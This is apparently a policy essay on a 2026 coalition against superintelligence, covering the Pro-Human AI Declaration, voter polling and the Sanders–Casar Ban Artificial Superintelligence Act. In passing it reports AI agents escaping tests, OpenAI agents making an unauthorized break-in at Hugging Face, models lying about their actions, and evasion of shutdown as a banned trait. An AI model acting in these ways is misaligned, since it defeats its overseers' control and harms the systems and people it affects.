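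The two conditions helped attract such different people. The first suits those who mainly fear losing control of AI, and the second suits those who think the public should decide, since voters could refuse a machine that every scientist considered safe. The conditions also allowed people to sign while disagreeing about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it "immoral", while Bengio described what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence".

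But the signatories did not say who would judge whether the conditions had been met. If 70 percent of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe and the rest expected a disaster, officials might disagree about whether that was a broad consensus. The signatories also disagreed about what they had asked for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

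The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the current, unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, claimed on this basis that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because the 95 percent would include people who had no opinion and people who would accept a race with some rules.

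### The closed meeting in New Orleans

A statement about a technology that does not exist yet offered little to teachers or parents with complaints about products already on sale, so the institute began work on a longer text. It held several workshops, including a trial meeting in Manhattan, and then brought about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans to finish it. This was the conference where Catherine Bracy wondered why she had never met most of the parents and religious leaders.

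*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the meeting, based on interviews with participants. Guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and the progressives who had urged Sanders to run for president. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the draft of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on the event's website gives January 26 to 28.

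The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017, by contrast, it gathered more than 100 technology leaders at Asilomar in California to write 23 principles for AI research, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, said she had seen corporate interests dominate other events because of their size and money. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder, said former colleagues now ran large corporations that were trying to build AGI before their rivals.

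Leaving out the companies addressed one complaint about the pause letter and the Bletchley Park summit, that people who profit from AI were helping to write the rules, but it did not make the meeting representative. The institute chose the guests and wrote the preamble, and people who attend a three-day conference on "keeping the future human" probably already agree with much of it. This makes it less surprising that 94 percent of participants approved even the least popular principle.

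Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent, told Nguyen that people on both sides quickly agreed on certain points, including that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons. The published text is narrower. Its only principle that mentions weapons concerns weapons of mass destruction, so it does not expressly rule out a drone that chooses its own targets.

The institute released the Declaration on March 4, 2026. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, had not been in New Orleans but helped draft the text, and both she and her union signed. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the watchdog Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio and Ralph Nader signed as individuals, as did Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and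 a co-founder of the AI Now Institute.

By late November, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed, according to the Declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute kept executives out of the drafting, but it now promotes the signature of Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, one of the four people the website names first. Suleyman may well support the Declaration sincerely, but his signature also suggests that an AI company can accept the text for now.

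### What each partner got

The Declaration groups its 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI; preventing a few companies from gaining too much power; children, families and relationships; personal freedom and privacy; and the accountability of AI companies.

*Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), an AFP report in Dawn, counts 34 principles, perhaps because the New Orleans draft lists one of them twice. The table sorts the 33 principles by the partner that gains most from each. Many serve several partners, so another reader might sort a few differently.

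| Partner | Principles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Human control (two principles); no superintelligence until the two conditions are met; an off-switch; no systems designed to copy or improve themselves or resist shutdown; review before development; independent safety standards; no irreversible loss of humanity's options | 8 |
| Parents | No exploiting children's emotional attachment; no stunting of their growth; tests of chatbots before release; no addictive design; criminal penalties for executives | 5 |
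| Religious groups | Protection of family, friendship and faith communities; no legal personhood for AI; freedom of speech and religious practice; AI that does not enfeeble people | 4 |
| Opponents of monopoly | No AI monopolies; no bailouts or exemptions; no undue influence over regulators | 3 |
| Unions | Shared prosperity; democratic support for major changes to work and society | 2 |
| Consumers generally | Privacy (two principles); honest claims; useful products; labels on AI content; AI that identifies itself; trustworthiness; liability (two principles); explanations of failures; professional duties for AI in fields such as medicine and law | 11 |

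Safety advocates gained the most from the declaration, as might be expected given who ran the meeting. They got a prohibition on superintelligence and a rule against AI that improves itself without having to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction, a word that does not appear in the text. A technology critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can sign because the prohibition would do no harm if she is right.

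The wording of the prohibition changed slightly, though the drafters may not have intended a difference in meaning. In 2025 the signatories wanted scientists to agree that development "will be done" safely, but now they want agreement that it "can be done" safely. These could differ if researchers invented a reliable way to control superintelligence, but using it would delay a product by two years. Development could then be done safely, but nobody could be confident that competing companies would accept the delay.

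Unions gained the least from the declaration. The preamble mentions people losing "most jobs", but the principles contain nothing on layoffs, collective bargaining or software that manages workers. Such subjects did come up at the conference. *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's report on the conference, describes discussions of unions, displaced workers, and algorithms that affect employment and lending. Richardson works for the G20 Interfaith Forum, which signed the declaration.

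The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed the Declaration but published a supplement on the day of the release. The Institute agreed with the "spirit" of the principles, but called for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful AI at work, copyright protection, civil rights for workers and a worker voice in research. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is "inevitable". This was a sensible way to join without accepting the Declaration's omissions, but people who read only the Declaration will not learn what labor wants. The Tech Institute is a separate entity from the AFL-CIO, so news reports that the AFL-CIO itself had signed were wrong, and Nguyen's article carries a correction.

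The principles also leave out other matters on which the partners might have quarreled:

- Racial and other discrimination by AI, the main concern of many AI ethics researchers.
- Data centers, electricity, water and the climate.
- Policing, immigration enforcement and most military uses.
- Whether Congress may override state AI laws.
- What the United States should do about China.

Some of the remaining principles are too vague to enforce. The declaration does not specify how broadly companies must share prosperity or how much influence over regulators is "undue". Other principles, such as labeling AI content that people could mistake for human work and denying AI legal personhood, are almost specific enough to serve as rules. Signatories only "agree with the spirit" of the list. Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, used that latitude to say that the provisions on liability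 and competition would need more work.

The looseness let each partner promote the text in its own way. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said Silicon Valley and the federal government were pursuing a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Ekō, a progressive campaign group, has a petition titled *Pro Human Declaration* that presents the same document as a fight against Musk, Altman and other billionaires who are getting "even more filthy rich". Ekō wants a million signatures, but its summary of the Declaration gives only the five themes, so a supporter could sign without learning that the Declaration would prohibit superintelligence. This resembles what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, except that in his examples people at least agree on a particular result.

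### The poll of likely voters

Before the launch, the Future of Life Institute had Tavern Research test the principles on 1,004 likely US voters. The online survey ran on February 19 and 20, 2026, and had a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that voters chose between pairs of opposing statements, the broadest of which set out two visions of AI.

In Statement A, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for harm. In Statement B, AI advances fast, the government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Eighty percent chose A and 10 percent chose B. Among people who voted in 2024, 89 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 73 percent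 of Trump voters chose A.

The result is good evidence that few voters in either party want to leave AI to the market, but poor evidence of support for any one promise in Statement A. A father who cares only about how chatbots affect children would have to choose A even if he had no objection to monopolies. Statement B also gives voters no reason to want faster AI development, such as new medicines or staying ahead of China, so voters were choosing between a list of benefits and a list of risks.

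The narrower pairs are more informative because each covers one subject:

| Subject | Chose the stricter view | Chose the looser view |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | 77% | 11% |
| Protecting children and relationships | 73% | 15% |
| Making companies responsible for harm | 72% | 15% |
| Preventing monopolies and sharing benefits | 69% | 16% |

The institute asked whether people agreed that development of superintelligence should be prohibited until both conditions were met, and 69 percent agreed while 9 percent disagreed. It did not report a result for this statement paired with an opposing one, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they hear no argument against it. A harder test would be to ask voters whether, if China continued, they would rather prohibit superintelligence anyway or build it first. Politicians who oppose a prohibition usually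 argue about China, so the 69 percent figure does not show how many people would still support one after a campaign.

The poll also had no questions about the subjects that divide the coalition, or about how much voters care. In other surveys that year, voters ranked AI low among their priorities. In February the institute had begun spending up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, presumably to change that. As a charity, it cannot campaign for candidates.

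### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

The Pro-Human Assembly drew nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom on September 15. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had announced the day before that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, would join Sanders and Bannon. The audience also heard from clergy, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The event was well timed, because AI agents had escaped from tests that summer and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slowdown.

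Sanders said that AI might surpass human intelligence and escape human control, and that the public had had almost no say. He promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He also hoped that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, who were to meet at the White House the following week, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI development.

Bannon, who spoke next, said his side were "not doomers" but would not give arrogant technology executives a free hand. He wanted to restrict any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China, and said of Chinese nationals in American laboratories, "Kick them out." *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report carried by WYSO, concludes that the two men showed little sign of agreement on how to regulate AI.

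Sanders and Bannon would both stop shipments of AI chips to China in the short term, since Sanders's data center bill would ban exports to countries without comparable laws. But Sanders would resume them if China adopted similar laws, whereas Bannon wants to keep American technology from China. A government could also use export limits to press China into a treaty, if it were willing to relax them in return.

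Bannon's plan to expel Chinese researchers is harder to combine with Sanders's treaty. Each government would want evidence that the other had paused, and scientists from both countries would have to share some technical knowledge to work out what to inspect. Expelling researchers would make that cooperation harder. It could also defeat Bannon's purpose, since people who know how American companies train their models would take that knowledge to China. And it would punish workers for where they were born, which most of the American left would oppose in any other industry.

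The event got attention. Curi (2026) wrote in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that AI was scrambling political alliances and putting new pressure on Washington. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*), though she may have been responding more to the companies' warnings than to the Assembly itself.

The Republicans in power did not change their position. The day before, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China win. The best-known conservatives in the coalition are broadcasters, pastors and think tank staff, who cannot vote on bills.

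### Whether the left should join them

Weingarten makes the main argument for the alliance. She told Nguyen that her union could have campaigned for child safety on its own but could put only so much pressure on lawmakers. She said lawmakers would become nervous if other unions, religious organizations and some allies from the other side joined in. Alan Minsky, who heads Progressive Democrats of America, said he could not foresee political opposition to the Declaration from the left or the right.

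Colin McGlynn's group, Demand Progress, goes further, saying in a note on the New Orleans event page that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever the reason, and that the quarrel between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" hurts both. That is true when both camps want the same clause in a bill, but not in general, because someone who worries that AI will help China overtake America may want AI to advance faster.

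Weingarten's argument is hard to rebut when it comes to the Senate, where Democrats will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. A Republican senator who fears a primary challenge will worry more about Bannon's listeners than about the teachers' union. Sanders cannot reach most of those listeners, though he has tried by writing for Fox News.

The newsletter Spitfire News makes the most developed case against working with the nationalist right, focusing on Humans First, a campaign group that signed the Declaration and employed organizers from both sides. The speakers at a town hall in Manhattan in March had backgrounds in left-wing organizing. Allen, who had left *War Room* to help start the group, sat in a back corner. The group's director of conservative coalitions was Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump who had helped organize the rally of January 6, 2021.

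The newsletter's main point is that Democrats may supply the votes for a bill, but the Trump administration would enforce a federal law, and officials such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, would enforce state ones. Humans First supported DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would have required children to get a parent's permission before opening an account with a companion chatbot. To comply, companies would probably have to check adults' ages too, often by collecting government IDs. Nearly everyone at the town hall raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them.

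Spitfire News also warns of harm to LGBTQ people. Marsha Blackburn, whose plan for AI a Humans First organizer had praised, co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act. According to the newsletter, she strongly implied that the act's real purpose was to keep children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read online. If a law forbids a chatbot to "harm" children, an official who shares that view could treat an honest answer about gender as harm.

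This objection is serious, but it has less to do with Bannon than it seems. Trump's officials would enforce a law passed in 2027 even if progressives had never allied with conservatives. The danger depends more on how much discretion the law gives those officials. They would find it hard to misuse a rule that AI must identify itself as AI, but much easier to misuse a rule against harmful content. Left-wing groups could ask for narrow definitions, or for a right to sue so that enforcement does not depend on the government, and a partner that refused such terms would show that it wanted officials to have that discretion.

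Another drawback of sharing a platform is that each speaker helps draw an audience for the others. Sanders is not responsible for what Bannon said about Chinese researchers, but he helped bring in the crowd and the cameras. A Chinese American engineer who came to support a treaty would have heard a demand to expel some of her colleagues. A joint letter avoids this problem because everyone who signs it approves the text in advance, whereas speakers at a rally can add their own demands.

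Humans First has also struggled to remain a joint project. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its left-wing organizers, called it a cross-partisan movement in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Alexander McCoy, who led its liberal wing, spoke of having "weird bedfellows". But by July the group was calling itself a "conservative social movement". The conservative site Townhall called that label a lie in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), which repeated a Fox News report that Green Party figures had organized some of the group's protests.

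Townhall and Spitfire News both point out that the Center for AI Safety helped start Humans First. The center also lent it money, which Ornstein said the group would repay from donations. Critics on the left suspect that Humans First is a front for the AI industry, while critics on the right suspect it is a front for the left. Neither side has shown that the center dictates what Humans First says, but a self-described grassroots movement is easier to attack when a lobbying organization paid for its launch.

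The event page for New Orleans lists staff from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Roosevelt Institute (a progressive think tank) and the Heritage Foundation (a conservative one), but none of these four organizations was among those endorsing the Declaration in April. The AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru's DAIR and Food & Water Watch are not on the participant list and did not endorse it in April either. None of the seven appears to have given a public reason. They may have objected to the text or to the other endorsers, or their boards may not have considered it yet, so their absence is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

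### From principles to bills

Turning the principles into law would force the partners to settle matters they left open:

| Principle | What a law must settle | Likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI content | How visible they must be | Little |
| Off-switch | Which systems need one, and who tests it | Little within the coalition |
| Child protection | How a company finds out who is a child | Parents' groups and privacy campaigners |
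| Shared prosperity | Taxes, public ownership, wages or just lower prices | Progressives and free-market conservatives |
| No AI monopolies | Whether to break companies up | Opponents of monopoly and business-minded signatories |
| No superintelligence race | Who decides that the conditions have been met, and what to do about China | Sanders and Bannon |

The partners are likely to stay united on labels and off-switches because these requirements burden companies, which are outside the coalition. They are likely to split over a law that burdens one partner to give another what it wants. Child protection is popular in every part of the coalition, but a chatbot company with ten million users, one million of them children, would have to check the age of all ten million to find the children. The Declaration also promises people power over their personal data, so a legislator would have to decide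 how much of that power to give up to protect children.

Florida shows how much easier it is to cooperate on projects that don't require a law. DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights passed the state senate, but the Republican speaker of the house refused to hold a vote. Five days after the Declaration came out, the Future of Life Institute announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies, which *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among its related news. The partners would produce a form for reporting harm from AI companions and a training course for crisis counselors, which a privacy group has no reason to oppose.

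Aguirre has since helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organizations whose plans include coordinating state, federal and international policy. The coalition could give the partners a place to negotiate specific clauses. The spring letter on workers' rights is a better model than the Declaration in one respect, because its signatories took a position on whether states could go further than Congress, although they did not have to satisfy Bannon.

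The prohibition on superintelligence would need the most careful drafting. If Congress let the president decide when scientists and the public were satisfied, Trump, who considers the danger a hoax, could lift it the day it took effect. If Congress kept the decision, the industry would have a reason to spend even more on elections. Sanders's permanent ban avoids this problem because it has no conditions to certify. But it goes further than the Declaration's signatories agreed to, and those who hope scientists will make superintelligence safe might not support it.

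## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23, 2026, eight days after he appeared with Steve Bannon. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day. Sanders and Casar had announced the bill on September 3, shortly before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

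The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval for advanced systems. Sanders's earlier data center bill would slow AI indirectly, by stopping construction.

### What counts as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition included systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so a company could not stop just short of it and leave the last step to a customer. It also covered AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

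This was very broad, since a chatbot that translates, drafts letters and solves math problems as well as an average adult arguably matches people across a broad range of tasks. By September 23 the sponsors had narrowed the wording. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

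The ban also covers AI that falls short of superintelligence but has what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions an AI's ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. The Hong Kong news site HK01, in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund a system with these characteristics.

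An AI system can therefore fall under the ban in three ways. The table applies each clause to two imaginary systems, one that outperforms people in most fields but obeys its operators, and one that can only design pathogens.

| Clause | Obedient system, better than people in most fields | Pathogen designer with no other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: exceeds humans across most domains | Banned | Not covered |
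| Destruction: could destroy or disempower humanity | Covered only if it has that capability | Probably not covered |
| Precursors: has one of the listed dangerous abilities | Probably banned | Banned |

### The obedient system

Sanders and Casar say they want to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control", but their ban would also apply to machines that humans can control, because its definition does not mention control. For example, the ability clause would ban a research hospital's system that outperforms specialists in medicine, law, engineering and most other fields, even if the system only answered questions, did nothing on its own and stopped whenever its operators told it to.

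Safety advocates have reason to want this, because a system that outperforms its inspectors might also be good at appearing obedient, and thieves could copy it and remove its restraints. But the hospital would lose a very useful tool, and Casar told reporters he was excited about the "medical breakthroughs" AI could bring. The British draft that Alex Sobel introduced in September would ban the hospital's system only if it could overpower or get around the state.

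A regulator would first have to decide which humans to compare an AI system with. Suppose the regulator tests the system in 20 fields, and it does better than the average adult in 18, the typical professional in 12 and the best specialist in five. It exceeds humans in most fields by the first two standards but not by the third. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026), a conservative critique, uses the strictest standard, the smartest people alive. If the regulator used average adults, the ban might cover systems that companies already sell.

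The choice of fields matters almost as much. A system would look superhuman sooner if the regulator tested it on 20 kinds of mathematics than on one kind of mathematics and 19 jobs that involve dealing with customers. The regulator would also have to choose between exams, which are easy to grade, and real work, which takes months to assess.

### The pathogen designer

Suppose a biology program can design a virus that would kill ten million people but cannot draft a contract or plan a budget. The ability clause does not cover it. The destruction clause probably does not either, because ten million deaths would leave more than 99 percent of humanity alive. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also describes that clause as covering systems able to "plan and execute" the destruction of humanity, but this program would need a person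 to make and release the virus.

The precursor clause covers the program because it helps people design biological weapons. To measure how much it helps, a regulator could ask 100 untrained people to plan a weapon, half using the program and half using an ordinary search engine. Experts would judge the plans without anyone building anything. If 12 people using the program and four using the search engine produced workable plans, that would suggest the program helped. The regulator would still have to decide how much help is too much, since a good textbook also provides some.

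The precursor clause may have a greater effect than the ban on superintelligence. Read literally, a ban on any system able to deceive people could cover most chatbots, since researchers have already caught models making false statements about what they had done. OpenAI's agents have shown they can carry out an unauthorized cyberattack. Raus's claim that a ban on superintelligence would stop AI from improving at all is an exaggeration if the ban covers only superintelligence, but it is less exaggerated if the ban covers any system that can deceive.

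Sanders and Casar probably do not intend to ban every chatbot, since they also want the department to supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities. Removal is difficult, however, because a model trained to refuse hacking requests may still be able to hack, and defensive work requires the same skill.

### The pause and who could end it

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The head of the new department would adjust the Act's threshold every year.

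Systems already on sale could presumably stay on the market. But the pause would forbid fine-tuning (training a finished model a little more), one of the main ways companies correct dangerous behavior, unless the bill made an exception for repairs. It would also stop a university laboratory from spending $5,000 to adapt a large open-source model for reading old manuscripts. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering only adaptations that cost more than $10 million.

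The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. The president would appoint the department's head, which would give him a lot of power over how long the pause lasts. A president who opposed the law could quickly appoint people who would write lenient rules, and one who wanted a long pause could leave posts empty. It is also unclear whether a department with 1,990 of its 2,000 posts filled would count as fully staffed.

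Under Sanders's March bill, by contrast, only Congress could lift the moratorium on data centers. That would make it much harder for a hostile president to end the moratorium, but also much harder to end it for good reasons. The ban on superintelligence would not expire, but the same department would enforce it, so a lenient secretary could weaken it by comparing AI only with the best human specialists. Safety advocates who distrust Trump would want Congress to write the main tests into the law.

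### The department, the penalties and other countries

After the pause, a company would have to submit its plans to the Department of Artificial Intelligence before building an advanced system, and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor the most capable systems at every stage. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, changed or disabled. A board of AI experts would advise the department.

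These powers fill a gap in the data center bill, which requires approval only before release. If a department had reviewed OpenAI's plans, it might have asked how the company intended to isolate the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but it might also have missed the flaw.

The approval process could lead to regulatory capture, a risk critics also saw in earlier licensing plans. But the computing threshold would exempt most small developers, at least while training a system that large remains expensive.

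Company decision-makers and people acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking the law. HK01 reports that employees without decision-making authority would instead be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A junior programmer who followed orders would therefore avoid prison, but would still have good reason to refuse.

Companies that violate the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the government could force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop it from doing business. The company could also forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. This could deter a company that develops only AI, but the threat is less believable for Google, because dissolving Google would also disrupt email and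 maps for billions of people. Prosecutors might find the penalty too drastic and settle instead, so a fine large enough to hurt might deter Google more.

Under the act, the United States would seek agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide, coordinate with its allies, and use measures such as export controls. The AI department would work with the State Department on this. But American companies would have to comply with the ban when the law took effect, whether or not other countries had agreed to one.

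Raus argues that China would not obey such rules and that a domestic ban would leave America vulnerable while companies such as DeepSeek kept working. This risk depends on the length of the pause, which has no maximum. President Trump told the United Nations on September 22 that America leads China "by a lot". If he is right, a six-month pause would reduce that lead without ending it, but a pause of several years could let China overtake the United States. Export controls would slow China but also give it another grievance in treaty negotiations.

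### Whose ideas are in the bill

Most of the bill's requirements for companies come from safety advocates, who have long worried about systems that evade shutdown, improve themselves or help people make weapons. Many also want an international agreement. The sponsors also make the advocates' main argument, that companies may build something nobody can control.

The left's case against concentrated corporate power appears mainly in the sponsors' explanations of the bill and in its penalties. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders says a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. Casar adds that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders's office also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their systems became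 too dangerous. Under these promises, each company decides for itself whether its systems are too dangerous, and the bill would give that decision to the government.

The penalties also reflect the left's distrust of corporations. Executives could go to prison, and the government could close their companies. The public department would serve both causes, because it would inspect dangerous systems and take decisions about them away from private owners.

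But the bill would do little to reduce the industry's power over other matters. A company with approved systems could still dominate its market, keep all the profits and use AI to hold down wages. The sponsors' summary offers nothing on several problems that unions and AI ethics researchers care about:

| What the summary leaves out | Who mainly wants it | Where it appears instead |
|---|---|---|
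| Protection from discrimination by AI | AI ethics researchers | The proposed AI Civil Rights Act |
| Help for workers AI replaces | Unions | The data center bill's conditions, and a separate House bill on mass unemployment |
| Limits on software that fires or disciplines people | Unions | California's "No Robo Bosses Act" |
| Disclosure of training data | AI ethics researchers and artists | California's AB 2013 |
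| Seats for workers on the advisory board | Unions | The British unions' 2023 letter asked for a similar voice |
| A local veto over data centers | Local campaigns | The data center bill's conditions |

Some of these demands are in other federal bills. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list of pending bills, includes the AI Civil Rights Act, from Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Edward Markey. Casar is a sponsor of the bill on mass unemployment.

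The lack of worker seats on the advisory board would have been the easiest omission to fix. Sanders wants the "most knowledgeable scientists in our country" to develop the rules, which makes sense for judging whether a system could evade shutdown. But the department would also decide what benefits justify a risk, and a nurse or a warehouse worker is as entitled to an opinion on that as a computer scientist. Critics who think AI scientists share a common ideology would have another reason to object to a board filled with them.

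Sanders built his March bill so that no group could get what it wanted without the others. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act separates the safety demands from the rest. A conservative who fears superintelligence but dislikes unions can more easily vote for it, and it does not directly stop electricians from building data centers. But unions also have less reason to spend money on it or supply volunteers, whom safety groups mostly lack.

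### Support from inside the companies

Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the "most likely outcome" of the current course was an existential catastrophe. He said he was not speaking for his employer.

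Their support was riskier than signing a general statement about extinction, because they were asking Congress to pause work their employers were paying for. But Cerón Uribe's reason was that the stakes are too high, which someone could believe even while thinking a wonderful result more likely than a terrible one.

Some of their bosses issued warnings the same week. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI could bring "upheaval and disarray", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in a separate briefing that badly managed AI could threaten "humanity as a whole". But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called only for "pacing" development. Casar said some people in the technology industry opposed a compulsory U.S. pause without an international agreement. He replied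 that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take.

### Doubts among safety advocates

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously but that a "more measured approach" was needed. Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. If both countries stopped together, neither would have to fear the other using the pause to get ahead, but such a deal could take years to negotiate.

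Andrea Miotti heads ControlAI, the group behind the British draft. He supports a ban but wants a narrower bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published by LBC, he counts the Sanders and Casar announcement as progress. ControlAI has given congressional offices of both parties its own draft, which would ban superintelligence but allow other AI development for defense and business. Miotti argues that slowing the development of superintelligence "would do nothing" about the risk of extinction.

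This goes too far, because a slower pace would give researchers and governments more time. His plan could still attract members of Congress who want better AI for the military, but it depends heavily on knowing in advance which systems might become superintelligent. If a company could unexpectedly create superintelligence while training a larger model, the pause would be a useful precaution, since it would stop the training before anyone had to decide whether the result was superintelligent.

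### Skeptics on the left

Richard Seymour's essay dismissing extinction warnings appeared a week before the sponsors introduced their bill. The left-wing case against the bill would follow from his view that the danger is imaginary and that talk of it makes AI sound powerful. Casar told the public that AI models are now "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", which is close to what Seymour thinks the companies want people to believe. The sponsors also quoted messages between OpenAI's agents, including "We should obey collective". A language model can produce such a sentence from its training text, but readers could easily take it for proof of a rebellious mind.

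A skeptic would not have to oppose the bill, though. The department and the pause would restrain large companies whatever one thinks of superintelligence, so a socialist who wants AI under public control has reason to support them. The main drawback for a skeptic is that members of Congress might spend months arguing over how to define superintelligence instead of working on the AI Civil Rights Act.

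### Milder Democratic plans and the White House

Casar chairs the Progressive Caucus, but he introduced the bill in his own name, and it does not commit the other members. Ro Khanna, another member, called on the same day for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is much less than a ban. Khanna had also preferred stricter standards to Sanders's data center moratorium.

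Other Democrats had their own plans. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible presidential candidate, released a proposal to regulate AI the day before Sanders introduced his bill. Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte wrote a draft law under which "independent verification organizations" would check on companies that continue building AI (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties had asked House leaders that month to speed up existing AI oversight bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow.

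These milder bills have a better chance of passing, but they would let a company build superintelligence as long as it published a safety plan and passed its audits. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone would therefore not consider them a solution.

Raus, speaking for opponents of new regulation, wants the government to enforce existing laws when AI commits fraud or breaks into computers. This works when a person uses AI to commit a crime, but less well for the attack on Hugging Face, because hacking laws generally punish intentional intrusion and nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to carry it out. Punishment after the fact would also be of little use if AI caused human extinction.

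Trump takes almost the opposite position from Sanders and Casar, whose bill would send people to prison for building superintelligence. In the same UN speech, he rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI" and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His administration has ruled out requiring companies to get a license before releasing new models, and in June he created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government first. Vice President J. D. Vance sounded less enthusiastic. In a remark Miotti quotes, he told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but he did not propose a law to make them stop.

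### After the November elections

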